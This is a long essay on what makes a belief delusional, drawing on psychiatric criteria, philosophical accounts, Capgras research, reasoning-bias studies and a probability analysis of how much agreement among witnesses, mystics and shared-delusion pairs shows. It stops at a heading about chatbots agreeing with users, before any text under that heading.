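*Understanding delusions* describes two hypothetical politicians with opposite views. Each is utterly convinced, ignores good arguments and considers the other's opinion plainly false, but neither is deluded. Coltheart and two colleagues compared a patient who explains away evidence against his delusion to a scientist who refuses to see that new data undermine her theory.

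People also sometimes give up their delusions. In 1959 the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients on a ward in Ypsilanti, Michigan, who each believed that he was Jesus Christ. One avoided the conflict, one gave up his delusion, and the third decided that the other two were mentally ill but did not think the same of himself. *The Certainties of Delusion* (2021), a philosophical paper, notes that patients may recognise their own claim as delusional when they imagine someone else making it. The philosopher Carolina Flores argues that deluded people can respond to evidence, but that other factors, such as their motives, interfere.

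People with delusions may still differ from the politicians in how much evidence they resist. Political disputes often depend on values and uncertain facts, whereas a patient who tells her doctor that she is dead is contradicted by the fact that she is speaking. But to judge fixity in this way, a clinician has to decide how strong the evidence against the belief is, which is close to deciding whether the belief is false. Dropping the word "false" from the definition therefore doesn't entirely remove the problem.

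The criterion is also of little use for claims that nobody can check. No one can show that the woman's belief resists conflicting evidence, because there is none to offer her.

### Beliefs that other people share

The exemption for shared beliefs makes sense because people learn most of what they believe from those around them, so a strange belief that is normal in someone's community is not a sign of illness. World Of Taxonomy's *Religious delusion* gives the ICD-11 version for religion, which compares the person's belief with what other members of her religious group accept as possible. The woman would therefore not be diagnosed as delusional if she belonged to a tradition that teaches the unity of minds. If she came to the same belief alone, she might be, though her reasons could be just as good.

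To apply the exemption, clinicians need to know what people ordinarily believe. In a 1998 British survey that Bell and colleagues cite, 41% of respondents believed in communication with the dead, 49% in heaven and 28% in hell. Most clinicians don't have such figures to hand, so they compare the patient with their own colleagues and friends.

Groups can share delusions. In *folie à deux*, a person takes on the delusion of someone close, often a parent, when the two live cut off from others. *The Certainties of Delusion* argues that patients who believe insects infest their skin would be just as deluded if they were all sent on holiday together, and that a person living in complete isolation could have a delusion with nobody there to disagree. It concludes that disagreement helps clinicians spot a delusion but isn't part of what a delusion is.

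The internet makes the exemption much harder to use, because almost any belief now has a community. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre (2026), in *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs*, gives the example of gangstalking, the idea that governments or other hostile groups single people out for surveillance and harassment. He says that as many as one person in 250 believes in it, and that believers have their own support groups. If the man with the neighbour joined one, and its members counted as a subculture, his belief would stop being a delusion under DSM-IV and ICD-11, even though he had learned nothing new about his neighbour.

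Pierre, like Jaspers, looks at where a belief came from. He suggests asking patients what makes them believe a claim. A young man he had admitted for methamphetamine use believed in various government conspiracies and told him to look at the website Infowars. Pierre found the same claims there and decided that the patient was only repeating what he had read.

He also separates delusions from conspiracy beliefs by what they are about. Deluded patients usually think other people are watching or targeting them, while conspiracy theories concern the world at large. In 2016 a man drove from North Carolina to Washington and fired shots in a pizzeria because he believed politicians were running a paedophile ring there. He was convinced, emotionally involved and ready to act, but he thought he was saving children and did not see himself as the target.

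The line is not always clear. Gangstalking, for example, is both a conspiracy theory and a belief about oneself. At the trial of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 and said he belonged to a secret order of Knights Templar, psychiatrists disagreed about whether he was psychotic or an extremist.

### Conviction and overvalued ideas

According to DSM-IV, conviction varies by degree. A person who holds an unreasonable belief less firmly than a deluded person would, and can admit that she might be wrong, has an overvalued idea. The distinction depends heavily on how certain a person feels, and in deluded people that certainty can rise and fall.

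People with delusions don't always act on what they say they believe. *Epistemic Benefits of Elaborated and Systematized Delusions in Schizophrenia* (Bortolotti, 2015) mentions a man who claimed that the nurses wanted to poison him but went on eating their food. Some philosophers conclude that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. Others reply that ordinary people also fail to act on their beliefs, and that some patients act on their delusions all too consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who was sure that he had a second head, belonging to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it, and was hospitalised with gunshot wounds.

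Psychiatrists may also choose between the two labels after deciding on the diagnosis. *Understanding delusions* reports Walker's complaint that psychiatrists call a belief delusion-like if they intend to diagnose psychosis, and overvalued if they don't. Compulsive gamblers, for example, often think a roulette number is lucky because it has just won, and some of their systems make them more likely to lose. Their beliefs are certain, persistent and false, yet psychiatrists do not usually call these gamblers psychotic.

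### How common delusion-like beliefs are

If delusions lie at one end of a range, ordinary people should have milder versions of them. In the Peters Delusions Inventory, a 1999 questionnaire, members of the public report whether, for example, people seem to drop hints about them or say things with a double meaning. Those who answer yes then rate how distressing the idea is, how often they think about it and how firmly they believe it. In the first study, healthy adults said yes to about a quarter of the items on average. Patients with psychosis scored higher as a group, but the two groups' scores overlapped considerably.

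Such answers need careful reading, because people sometimes do drop hints. The gangstalking figure, one person in 250 or 0.4%, is more striking, because DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision of DSM-5, puts the prevalence of delusional disorder at about 0.2%, according to Palo Alto University's *What is Delusional Disorder?*. Some believers in gangstalking may have schizophrenia or another illness, but the comparison suggests that many people with delusion-like beliefs never receive that diagnosis. *Realising the Potential of General Population Research* warns of a "clinician's illusion". Clinicians mostly meet people whose beliefs have brought them into treatment, so they may overestimate how often unusual beliefs go with illness.

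The separate ratings matter because a belief can score high on one and low on another. The woman might give her belief the highest score for conviction and the lowest for distress, while the man might be less sure of his but lie awake over it. Pierre also looks at preoccupation, action and emotional investment as well as conviction. Many people say they believe in angels or aliens, but they seldom think about them and, when pressed, admit they aren't sure.

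### Bortolotti's account

Bortolotti concludes that delusions are continuous with ordinary irrational beliefs. On her account, we call a belief delusional when it seems central to the speaker's identity and we find it both implausible and unshakeable. This covers a patient with schizophrenia and a committed conspiracy theorist. It would also cover an amateur singer in one of her examples, who is convinced of his own talent and puts a friend's honest criticism down to envy.

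In *What Makes a Belief Delusional?*, Bortolotti, Gunn and Sullivan-Bissett support the comparison by citing studies of people who believe that aliens abducted them. Many of these people seem to have woken up while still paralysed, as sometimes happens after dreaming sleep, and hallucinated figures around the bed. They look for an explanation and collect evidence for the one they have chosen. Even those who know about sleep paralysis tend to reject it as the cause. The believers are as sincere and as resistant to argument as many deluded patients, and in one study they had stronger physical reactions to recordings of their own stories than people with post-traumatic stress disorder had to theirs.

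Williams objects that Bortolotti's concept of delusion is too broad, because it groups clinical delusions with beliefs that have quite different causes and effects, such as a witch-hunter's. Bortolotti accepts that her concept will be useful for some purposes and not others. She is mainly concerned that people stop listening to anyone whose belief they have labelled delusional, and she thinks the label alone is never a good enough reason to do so.

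Delusions could be irrational in the same ways as other beliefs and still differ importantly from them, if they are irrational to a much greater degree. Blood pressure also varies continuously, and doctors have good reason to treat it when it is very high.

Bortolotti's account also describes how a belief looks to other people, so it can apply to a person who is right. Mitchell's listeners found her reports implausible and could not talk her out of them. If exposing the corruption was central to how she saw herself, they were correct, on this account, to call her delusional. The account describes well how people use the word, but it is a poor guide for someone who wants to know whether her own belief is true.

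### Wittgenstein's certainties

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* offers a different comparison, an imagined king who was brought up to believe that the world began with him. The philosopher G. E. Moore, a defender of common sense, could not prove the king wrong. At most, Moore could convert him to another way of looking at the world.

*The Certainties of Delusion* argues that delusions are certainties that have gone wrong, where a certainty is a belief held so firmly that no evidence would weaken it. Most adults are certain in this sense that Santa Claus does not exist. A few certainties are what philosophers call hinges, meaning that giving them up would change many other beliefs. If the king who believes the world began with him gave up that belief, ancient ruins would become evidence that the world is older than he is. Everyone needs hinges, because nobody can support every belief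 with another one.

John Campbell had already proposed that delusions are hinges. He thought they change the meaning of a patient's words, so that "following me" no longer means to him what it means to his doctor. Critics replied that doctor and patient could then hardly talk to each other. *The Certainties of Delusion* suggests that most delusions are simply one extra certainty on top of the normal ones. This would explain why patients often know that their claim sounds extraordinary and don't expect others to believe it.

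The comparison shows that a sane person can hold a belief without evidence and refuse to give it up. But the strict definition doesn't fit every delusion, since one of the three patients in Ypsilanti gave his up and others waver. It also doesn't help anyone decide which certainties to keep, because the woman and the man could both say that theirs needs no support. Many ordinary certainties do get an indirect test. Someone who was wrong about his own name would soon run into trouble, but the king might rule all his life without discovering his mistake.

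### What the criteria are good for

Bell and colleagues say that clinicians usually decide whether a belief is delusional on practical grounds, such as how much distress or danger it causes. Some definitions explicitly require that the belief jeopardise the person's day-to-day functioning. These are reasonable things for a doctor to ask about, but they have little to do with whether the belief is justified.

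Bortolotti describes a lawyer called Simon whose colleagues threatened him with a malpractice suit. He prayed in front of an open Bible and found that wax from two candles had run down and marked certain words. From then on he saw revelations in candle wax, including that he was the living son of David. They meant nothing to his family or his Baptist friends but gave him strength, and his life does not seem to have suffered much. Simon may not have needed treatment, though he had very poor evidence for his belief. The woman whose husband was deceiving her, by contrast, lay awake for years over a belief that was true.

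Losing a delusion can also do harm, because a patient who stops believing he is a famous broadcaster has to accept that he has been ill for years. A good clinician might therefore leave one baseless belief alone and treat another, depending on how each affects the person's life.

If a psychiatrist told the man with the neighbour that he had a delusion, this would not directly show that the neighbour was innocent, because the core wording of DSM-5 does not require anyone to check the accusation. The diagnosis would be what Huemer calls an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that the man's certainty is a poor guide to the truth. How strong that reason is depends on what the psychiatrist knows. The diagnosis has good grounds if the psychiatrist has seen him find messages in many unrelated things, such as parked vans and the weather forecast. But a psychiatrist who merely finds his story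 unlikely could be making the same mistake as the people who dismissed Martha Mitchell.

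## Why delusions are believed so firmly

A man who is certain that his neighbour is sending him signals may be reasoning normally about strange experiences, in which porch lights and parked vans strike him as messages. Perhaps most people who felt what he feels would draw the same conclusion. If so, careful reasoning would not protect someone who had such experiences from delusion. But his reasoning may also be faulty, since a healthy person with strange experiences would look for a more ordinary explanation. In that case, he has lost part of what he would need to discover his mistake.

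### Maher's case for normal reasoning

The psychologist Brendan Maher argued that deluded people reason normally. He thought a person forms a delusion to explain an abnormal experience, much as a scientist forms a hypothesis to explain an odd result. Nie (2016), in *Delusional Beliefs, Two-Factor Theories, and Bizarreness*, quotes Maher's view that the pathology lies "in the neuropsychology of experience" rather than of reasoning.

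In *Psychosis and Intelligibility*, the philosopher Jeppsson (2021), who has had psychosis herself, uses the film *The Matrix* to illustrate how false beliefs can be understandable. Its hero, Neo, believes he lives in a flat and works in an office, but he is actually lying in a pod while machines feed experiences into his brain. Almost everything he believes is false, but the audience has no trouble understanding him, because he believes what he sees.

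Maher knew that many deluded people admit they would not believe anyone else who told them the same story. He thought people can dismiss a weak or fleeting experience but not one that is intense or lasts long enough. Jeppsson partly agrees. She often sees a stranger in the mirror, with a face very like her own but not quite right. She can usually dismiss this as an illusion, but it takes far more effort than dismissing the apparent bend in an oar that is half under water.

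### The missing feeling in Capgras delusion

Much of the debate has been about the Capgras delusion, which the student had when she took her father for an impostor. In 1990 Ellis and Young proposed an explanation of the kind Maher had in mind. When a healthy person recognises a familiar face, her body also responds slightly, and researchers can measure this as a change in how well her skin conducts electricity. They suggested that in Capgras patients, damage has cut the connection between recognising a face and responding to it. A patient sees a face that looks just like his wife's, but his body responds as it would to a stranger's.

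If so, these patients' skin should respond no differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces. Four studies have confirmed this, according to Nie.

The patient may never consciously reason from "I feel nothing when I look at her" to "she is an impostor". Max Coltheart argues that people are not aware of the bodily response, so they cannot notice that it is missing. The patient may simply seem to see a woman who looks very like his wife but is not her. If so, his belief feels to him like something he has seen, which would help explain why he is so sure of it.

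### What the missing feeling is worth

Coltheart and two colleagues calculated in 2010 that a reasonable person with this experience would believe that the woman was an impostor. They assumed that the odds of her being a stranger were 1 to 100 before the experience, and that the missing response was 1,000 times as probable if she was a stranger as if she was his wife. Multiplying the two gives odds of 10 to 1 that she was a stranger, a probability of about 91%.

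Ryan McKay objected that no reasonable husband would start from odds of 1 to 100, because he would then expect to find a double in his wife's place about once in every hundred times he saw her. Suppose instead that a perfect double has replaced one wife in ten million, and keep the likelihood ratio of 1,000. Among ten million husbands, one is facing a double and feels nothing when he looks at her. About 10,000 of the others, or one in 1,000, also feel nothing, because they are tired, ill or brain-injured. A husband who feels nothing therefore has only about a one in 10,000 chance of facing an impostor. The missing feeling has made the idea 1,000 times more probable, but it is still almost certainly false.

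The patient's experience continues after the first breakfast, but the later mornings aren't independent evidence of an impostor, because an injury that removes the feeling on Monday also removes it on Tuesday. If he treated them as independent, three mornings would give a likelihood ratio of a billion, and the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of the impostor. But if one husband in 100,000 has a lasting injury of this kind, 100 of the ten million feel nothing every morning, compared with the one who really is living with a double, so the chance of an impostor never rises above about 1%. Healthy people could easily make the same mistake of treating repeated experiences as independent evidence, which would explain why Maher found that long-lasting experiences are so persuasive.

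The calculation shows that the patient is wrong to be convinced, but not that his reasoning is abnormal, because many healthy people also ignore base rates.

### One fault or two?

In 1995 Tranel and colleagues reported patients whose skin responded no differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces, but who did not think that anyone had replaced their relatives. This suggests that the missing response is not enough on its own to cause the delusion.

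This is the main argument for two-factor theories, which hold that a delusion requires both a strange experience and a fault in how the person forms or evaluates beliefs. Coltheart says that a theory of delusion has to explain where the idea came from and why the patient doesn't reject it. In Capgras delusion, the missing response suggests the idea of an impostor, and the patient doesn't reject it even when his friends, his doctor and the woman herself tell him he is wrong. Coltheart attributes this failure to damage to the right frontal lobe.

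McKay thinks the fault occurs earlier, when the patient adopts the belief. He thinks such patients give too much weight to explaining their experience and too little to how improbable the explanation is. In his view, they can then keep the belief without any further fault, because a double good enough to fool the husband would also fool his friends, so their word is weak evidence.

Both versions have to explain why many people with a single delusion are sensible about everything else. If a patient has lost the ability to reject absurd ideas, he should believe many of them. Coltheart replies that the ability is impaired rather than abolished. Nie suggests that it has several parts, including one that notices when an idea is bizarre, and that different patients may fail to reject a delusion because of damage to different parts.

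Ema Sullivan-Bissett and Paul Noordhof have defended the view that a single factor is enough to explain a delusion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they define a factor as an abnormality that helps explain an abnormal belief. The patients without the delusion must differ from those with it in some way, but the difference may lie within the normal range. Some may be more suspicious than others, or quicker to believe what they see. Similarly, not every smoker gets lung cancer, but doctors don't conclude that those who do must have had another disease first. The two groups may also differ in their experiences, because a skin test measures only one part of the experience of seeing a face.

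In *Monothematic delusion* (2018), Sullivan-Bissett takes neither side but describes how a person can miss a better explanation because it seems too implausible to consider seriously. A Capgras patient may dismiss the suggestion of brain damage in this way, since his eyesight and memory seem to him to be working well.

Patients like Tranel's therefore show that the missing response is not enough to cause a delusion, but they do not show that deluded patients reason abnormally. To show that, researchers have to test how deluded people reason about subjects unrelated to their delusions.

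### The beads task

In the best-known test, the experimenter shows a participant two jars of coloured beads. One might be 60% blue and 40% red, and the other 40% blue and 60% red. The experimenter then draws beads one at a time from one jar, and the participant may ask for as many as she likes before deciding which jar it is. In a 1988 study, Huq, Garety and Hemsley found that patients with delusions asked for fewer beads than others. Researchers call this jumping to conclusions, which they usually define as deciding after one or two beads.

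How hasty it is to decide after two beads depends on the proportions of colors in the jars. If they are 85 to 15, two blue beads in a row make it 97% probable that the jar is the mostly blue one, so deciding then is sensible. If they are 60 to 40, the probability is only 69%.

Ward and Garety, in *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, count more than 50 studies, most of which found that people with delusions and psychosis make decisions on little evidence. The link between this tendency and delusions in particular is less clear. Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias*, combined 14 studies of 770 people with psychosis and found that the odds of having delusions were 1.52 times as high among those who jumped to conclusions. If half of the people who did not jump to conclusions had delusions, about 60% of those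 who did would have them. The correlation between the number of beads people asked for before deciding and the severity of their delusions was only −0.09, and the true correlation may be zero.

Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues (2021), in *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*, tested 817 people with a first episode of psychosis and 1,294 people from the general population, using 60:40 jars and up to 20 beads. After adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and country, they found that the patients asked for 1.4 fewer beads on average. When they also adjusted for IQ, the difference shrank to 0.3 and was no longer statistically significant. They estimated that IQ accounted for 79% of the effect.

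Everyone in this study saw the same sequence of beads. The first two were different colours, so anyone who decided after two beads had no more reason to favour either jar than before the first. Even all 20 beads, 12 blue and 8 red, made the mostly blue jar only about 84% probable. The task may have been hard to understand, though participants had a practice round, and people who do worse on intelligence tests may have been more likely to misunderstand it.

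Tripoli and colleagues conclude that jumping to conclusions in psychosis may be part of a general cognitive impairment. It could still do harm, because psychosis itself may lower test scores, and someone who reasons less well in general may also be worse at rejecting a strange idea. But a general impairment would not explain delusions in particular. In this study, patients with more severe delusions did not ask for fewer beads before deciding. In the general population, people who reported more psychotic-like experiences did ask for fewer, even after the researchers allowed for IQ.

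Other results are mixed. In *Data Gathering Bias*, the odds of jumping to conclusions were 8.4 times as high for patients with a first episode of psychosis as for a comparison group, and still 5.2 times as high after adjusting for IQ, education, cannabis use, age and sex. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) found that 28 patients with delusions were hastier than two groups of healthy people. But the 35 healthy people who were prone to delusion-like ideas were no hastier than the 32 who were not, and were less hasty on the easier jars.

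*Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* describes a version of the task that uses fish instead of beads. On this version, 53% of 300 patients and 41% of 51 healthy people jumped to conclusions. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few healthy people the study could easily have missed a real one. Among the patients, jumping to conclusions did not correlate significantly with how convinced they were of their delusions.

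Some of the apparent link between delusion-like beliefs and jumping to conclusions may come from participants who weren't paying attention. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a 2023 study by Sulik and colleagues in which the link shrank severely or disappeared once they removed careless participants. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), a meta-analysis of patients and the general public, concluded that either the two are unrelated or the usual measures of them are poor. Steps to improve data quality made no difference in that analysis.

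The beads task is therefore weak evidence for a second fault. It also measures how soon people decide, not how sure they are or whether they would change their minds.

### Disconfirming evidence and confident mistakes

Steffen Moritz and Todd Woodward developed tests that come closer to measuring how firmly delusions are held. In one, people learn that a girl, Jenny, can't fall asleep, and rate several explanations, such as that she is nervous about an exam or excited about Christmas. They then learn that she can't wait for the morning and is wondering how many presents she will get. Healthy people lower their rating of the exam explanation, but people with schizophrenia tend to lower it less, which researchers call a bias against disconfirmatory evidence.

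Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan, in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, could include only eight studies of this bias, compared with 35 on jumping to conclusions. They concluded that it is associated with delusions. It fits the two-factor theory better than jumping to conclusions does, because it concerns how people respond after they have adopted an idea. The stories used to test for it are about people like Jenny, not the participants' own delusions, so emotional attachment to a delusion can't explain the result.

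Moritz and Woodward also studied how sure people are of their mistakes. In one of their memory tasks, the experimenter reads out words and the participant answers each with a related word. Later the participant says who came up with each word and how sure she is. Patients with schizophrenia make more errors than healthy people, but the two groups differ more in confidence. Patients tend to be surer of their errors than healthy people are, and less sure of their correct answers.

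Moritz and Woodward call the result knowledge corruption, meaning that errors make up a large share of what a person feels certain of. Suppose two people each get 80 answers right and 20 wrong. One is certain of 60 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 6% of what she feels certain of is false. The other is certain of 50 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 19% is false. Their memories are equally accurate, but his certainty is a much worse guide. He feels certain of 62.5% of his right answers and 60% of his wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1, compared with nearly 4 for her.

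These results come from patients with schizophrenia as a group, and some patients in such studies have no current delusions. Healthy people are also surer of their wrong answers than their right ones on Koriat's misleading questions. Poor resolution may therefore help a delusion take hold without being what distinguishes deluded people from others.

### When ordinary things feel important

The Capgras delusion concerns one subject and often follows brain damage. The man with the neighbour is more like people who develop psychosis without any known injury, for whom many things begin to seem significant at once. Jaspers described a delusional mood that comes before the delusion. According to *Meaningfulness and attachment*, he wrote that patients feel something suspicious is going on, though they can't say what, and that "everything gets a *new meaning*".

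The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed in 2003 that this feeling comes from aberrant salience. Dopamine normally helps mark out events that matter, such as a sound that signals food or danger. In psychosis, Kapur suggested, the brain releases dopamine at the wrong times, so a passing car may seem as important as a warning shout. The person looks for an explanation, and the one he settles on is the delusion. Holstein (2018), in *Betekenis in de psychose*, objects that Kapur describes psychosis in terms of meaning without a theory of what meaning is.

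Jeppsson describes what the feeling is like. She was walking her dogs after dark, at a time of great stress, when an ordinary house suddenly looked sinister. She did not hallucinate, but it was as if she were watching a horror film in which the camera work and music made the house seem very frightening. She shrugged it off, but she thinks this would have been much harder if many such experiences had come together.

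A related theory starts from prediction error, the mismatch between prediction and perception that, in Picard's view, goes unregistered in an ecstatic seizure. Normally an error signal prompts the brain to revise its picture of the world. Someone who expects a quiet street and hears a crash should revise quickly. *Delusion, Proper Function, and Justification* quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's account of how this can go wrong:

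1. The brain produces false error signals, or gives them too much weight, so ordinary events seem to need explaining.
2. The errors keep coming, and eventually force a deep revision in which a conspiracy, for example, becomes the least surprising explanation.
3. The new belief shapes what the person expects and therefore what he perceives, so later events seem to confirm it.

On this account, the man's belief is partly responsible for how the porch light looks to him. The account also makes it less clear whether a delusion involves one fault or two, because it treats perceiving and believing as parts of a single process. It can also cover Capgras delusion. The patient's brain predicts a feeling of warmth when he sees his wife, the feeling doesn't come, and believing that she is an impostor removes the prediction error.

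Neither theory explains very well why the man settled on his neighbour instead of, say, his employer. But if either is right about him, he would be about as likely to have his feeling of significance if his belief were false as if it were true.

Fear may also keep the belief in place. Matthews (2024), in *On Bizarre and Non-Bizarre Delusions*, argues that a person with a delusion of persecution is certain of it because he feels so immediately and strongly that he is in danger. New evidence does not calm the feeling, just as statistics on air safety seldom cure a fear of flying. She cites studies that link such delusions with high anxiety, but this doesn't show that anxiety sustains the delusion, because believing that someone is out to harm you would itself cause anxiety.

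### Rob Sips's stream of insights

In *Psychosis as a Dialectic of Aha- and Anti-Aha-Experiences* (2019), the philosopher Rob Sips describes how his own psychosis began. At first, he suddenly found new ways of looking at problems he had been struggling with. Later the whole world looked different to him, even the people and places he knew best. In a passage that Laukkonen and colleagues quote, he calls this an "accelerating stream" of aha moments.

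Sips (2018), in *Niveaus van herstel na psychose*, compares an aha moment to suddenly seeing a chess game differently although no piece has moved. He also describes the anti-aha moment, a sudden insight that does not fit what a person already believes, as when someone passionately defending a view in an argument suddenly sees that it is wrong. In ordinary life this overturns one opinion, but he says that in psychosis it can undermine everything a person normally takes for granted, including their relation to their own body and to other people. Sips, Van Duppen and colleagues (2021), in *Psychosis as a dialectic of aha- and anti-aha-experiences*, write that people often report abrupt insights during psychosis.

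Locke's argument from contradictory sects applies here to a single person, since perspectives that keep overturning one another can't all be right. Sips also reports losing certainties he had always relied on, which suggests that psychosis isn't simply too much certainty. Jeppsson thinks this loss is why a delusion can be so welcome. A theory that explains everything gives a frightened and confused person a powerful feeling of finally understanding.

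### When the fault affects the check

During psychosis, Jeppsson's sense of whether a conclusion followed from her reasoning became unreliable. An old car might remind her of her PE teacher, who would remind her of football, which would remind her of her friend Tom. Normally she knows that these are only associations, but in psychosis the same train of thought could seem to be evidence that Tom was planning to hurt her. Reasoning that made a conclusion only probable could also seem to prove it.

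She did not feel that she was reasoning badly. People don't usually check whether their reasoning works before relying on it, and she went on trusting hers. She could catch a few odd inferences by comparing them with the rest, but when most of her thinking was affected, she had nothing sound to compare them with.

She had also lost what she calls her bedrock, which consists of certainties like Wittgenstein's hinges, for example that tables don't think. At one point her experiences alternated between normal and bizarre, and her psychiatrist tried to persuade her to trust the normal ones. She found it painfully obvious that each of his arguments assumed the normal experiences were the true ones. She was right, as one would expect of a philosopher, but this left her unable to use his help.

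Others come to see the help they are offered as part of what they believe is happening to them. Sips interviewed a university-educated man he calls Dean, who believed he had an important role in negotiations between world leaders and that "they" had been testing him since primary school. He was on strong medication and spoke about this quite calmly, nine years after his last acute episode. He told Sips that the interview might be part of the test.

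Knowing that an experience is false does not always make it stop. *Intellectual Humility for Coping* (Dickson, 2025) is a philosopher's account of living with hallucinations. Dickson still hears a voice after working out that nobody else can hear it, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. He can easily tell that a whisper in his ear is unreal when nobody is near him, but in a busy room he often can't tell which voices are real, and trying to work it out each time made him more anxious.

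Unlike most people, Dickson also sees a hollow mask as hollow. A psychiatrist told him this was a perceptual deficit. His perception differs from other people's but isn't worse at everything, so he can't assume he is wrong whenever he disagrees with them. He also can't trust his own view over theirs by default in the busy room.

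## When other people, or chatbots, agree with you

Someone who doubts her own certainty can ask whether other people share it. When convictions conflict, as they did among Locke's sects, most of them must be wrong. But agreement does not by itself show that people are right. It supports a belief only if those who agree could have disagreed and did not all get the belief from the same source.

Suppose money is missing from an office and there is a 10% chance that Smith took it. A witness saw someone leaving in the dark. She would name Smith 60% of the time if it was him and 10% of the time if it was not, so her statement has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the chance to 40%. Two equally reliable witnesses, who watched from other windows and have spoken to nobody, also name Smith. The three ratios multiply to 216, which raises the chance that he took the money to 96%.

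Now suppose the other two saw nothing and are repeating what she told them. They would name Smith whenever she did, whether or not Smith was guilty, so their statements have a likelihood ratio of 1, however sincere they are. Many real witnesses fall in between, because they saw something themselves but also heard what others think.

| What the other two witnesses do | Likelihood ratio of all three statements | Chance that Smith is guilty |
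|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first witness | 6 | 40% |
| Repeat her half the time, otherwise judge for themselves | about 13 | 59% |
| Always judge for themselves | 216 | 96% |

Even doubtful witnesses can be convincing together. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, imagines one witness who puts John at the crime scene, another who says he has a gun, and a third who says he deposited a large sum in his bank account soon after the robbery. But Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, reports a result from probability theory that agreement adds support only if each witness has some individual credibility. If each would accuse John equally often whether or not he was guilty, each accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1. Multiplying these ratios still gives 1, so the witnesses' agreement doesn't make his guilt more likely.

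### What agreement among mystics shows

Like the woman, mystics in many traditions have reported that all things are one. The philosopher C. D. Broad argued that when people from different times and places describe similar experiences, it is reasonable to think they are in touch with some aspect of reality, unless there is a positive reason to doubt it. According to *C.D. Broad (1930)*, an outline of his essay on the subject, he compared people who have no religious experiences to people who are tone-deaf. On this comparison, mystics could be right even though most people never experience what they describe.

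However, a tone-deaf person can check that musicians hear something. She can play a recording to two of them in separate rooms, ask each to write down the tune, and compare what they wrote. If she changes the recording, they both write down a different tune. Nobody has a test like this for the claim that all minds are one.

It is also unclear how far mystics agree. *Mystical Religious Experience as a Rational Basis for Theism* (exapologist, 2007), a blogger's notes on the philosopher William Rowe, lists the features that one kind of mystical experience shares across traditions. The mind empties of its usual thoughts and sensations, and the person experiences absolute oneness, peace and timelessness, along with something that seems divine and ultimately real. But if scholars count an experience as this kind only when it includes oneness, everyone they count will report oneness. They would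 leave out a nun who sees angels, so her report wouldn't count as disagreement.

Perennialists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, think mystical experience is the same everywhere and only the descriptions differ. Constructivists reply that a mystic's training and beliefs shape the experience itself. Training also makes the reports less independent, because novices learn from teachers and books what to expect. A thousand monks of one order may therefore count for little more than a few independent witnesses. Traditions have also borrowed from each other. For example, medieval Christian and Muslim mystics both drew on the followers of Plotinus, who taught that everything comes from the One.

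Even people who have never heard of one another may agree because their brains are alike. Most people see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal, though the lines are the same length. Mystical experiences could be similar for the same reason, since an electric current was enough to give the man in Geneva one.

More reports would not solve this problem. In the earlier example, natural causes gave 10 people in every 1,000 an experience of unity, and contact with a real unity would add another five. If someone knew that the natural rate was exactly 10 in 1,000, she could find out whether all minds are one by surveying a million people. She would find about 15,000 such experiences if they are and about 10,000 if they are not. But nobody can measure the natural rate separately, so a count of 15,000 might only mean that natural causes produce more of these experiences than she had thought.

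The fact that people who agree have the same brain process does not by itself discredit their agreement, because true beliefs have causes in the brain too. But we can't test whether mystics' reports depend on minds being connected, because nobody can separate all minds to see whether the reports change.

The agreement is better evidence about experience. It suggests that people can enter a state in which ordinary thoughts and the sense of being separate disappear. According to W. T. Stace, the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought mysticism offered no truths, only fine attitudes towards truths that science had found. That goes too far if the existence of such a state counts as a truth. But the state doesn't show that the woman is right about what minds are.

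### Shared delusions

In 1877, the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, in which people who live cut off from others share a delusion. According to the summary in *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, they held that the delusion passes from a dominant person with a mental illness to a healthy companion, and that the companion's delusion soon fades once the two separate. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* (Shaikh and Lai, 2022) describes twins who both said that a "magic man" lived in their bodies and made them weak. The second twin's delusion disappeared soon after doctors put the sisters in different hospital units, although she was also taking an antipsychotic.

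The companion is often less healthy than the original description suggests. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 cases published between 1993 and 2005. Twelve of the companions had another diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression, and doctors treated only eight by separation alone. Social isolation was a factor in 27 cases, and all but one of the pairs were close family. In 98% of cases the companion's delusion was as intense as the first patient's, so comparing how sure they were would not have shown who had the idea first.

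The first patient learns almost nothing from the companion's agreement, because the companion is repeating his own view. Suppose the man who sees signals in his neighbour's porch light has a wife who goes along with 95% of his suspicions when they are true and 90% when they are false. Her agreement multiplies the odds that a suspicion is true by only about 1.06. Doubt from someone who nearly always agrees is more informative. She doubts 10% of his false suspicions and only 5% of his true ones, so her doubt should halve his odds.

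At first, the wife should weigh her husband's story as she would any single witness's testimony. They go wrong when each starts to count the other as a second witness. She could add independent evidence by watching the porch light from another window. If she recorded the same flickers as he did, they would know that the light was flickering, but not that the flickers were a code.

Online groups of believers have the same problem on a larger scale. If one adult in 250 believes in gangstalking, a country with 100 million adults has 400,000 believers. A man who joins a forum with 10,000 members may be impressed that so many strangers tell the same story, but the forum could have that many members even if nobody were following any of them. They joined because they already believed it, and anyone who stops believing is likely to leave. Members can still learn that others have had similar experiences,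 and what has helped those people sleep or keep their jobs.

### How a chatbot comes to agree

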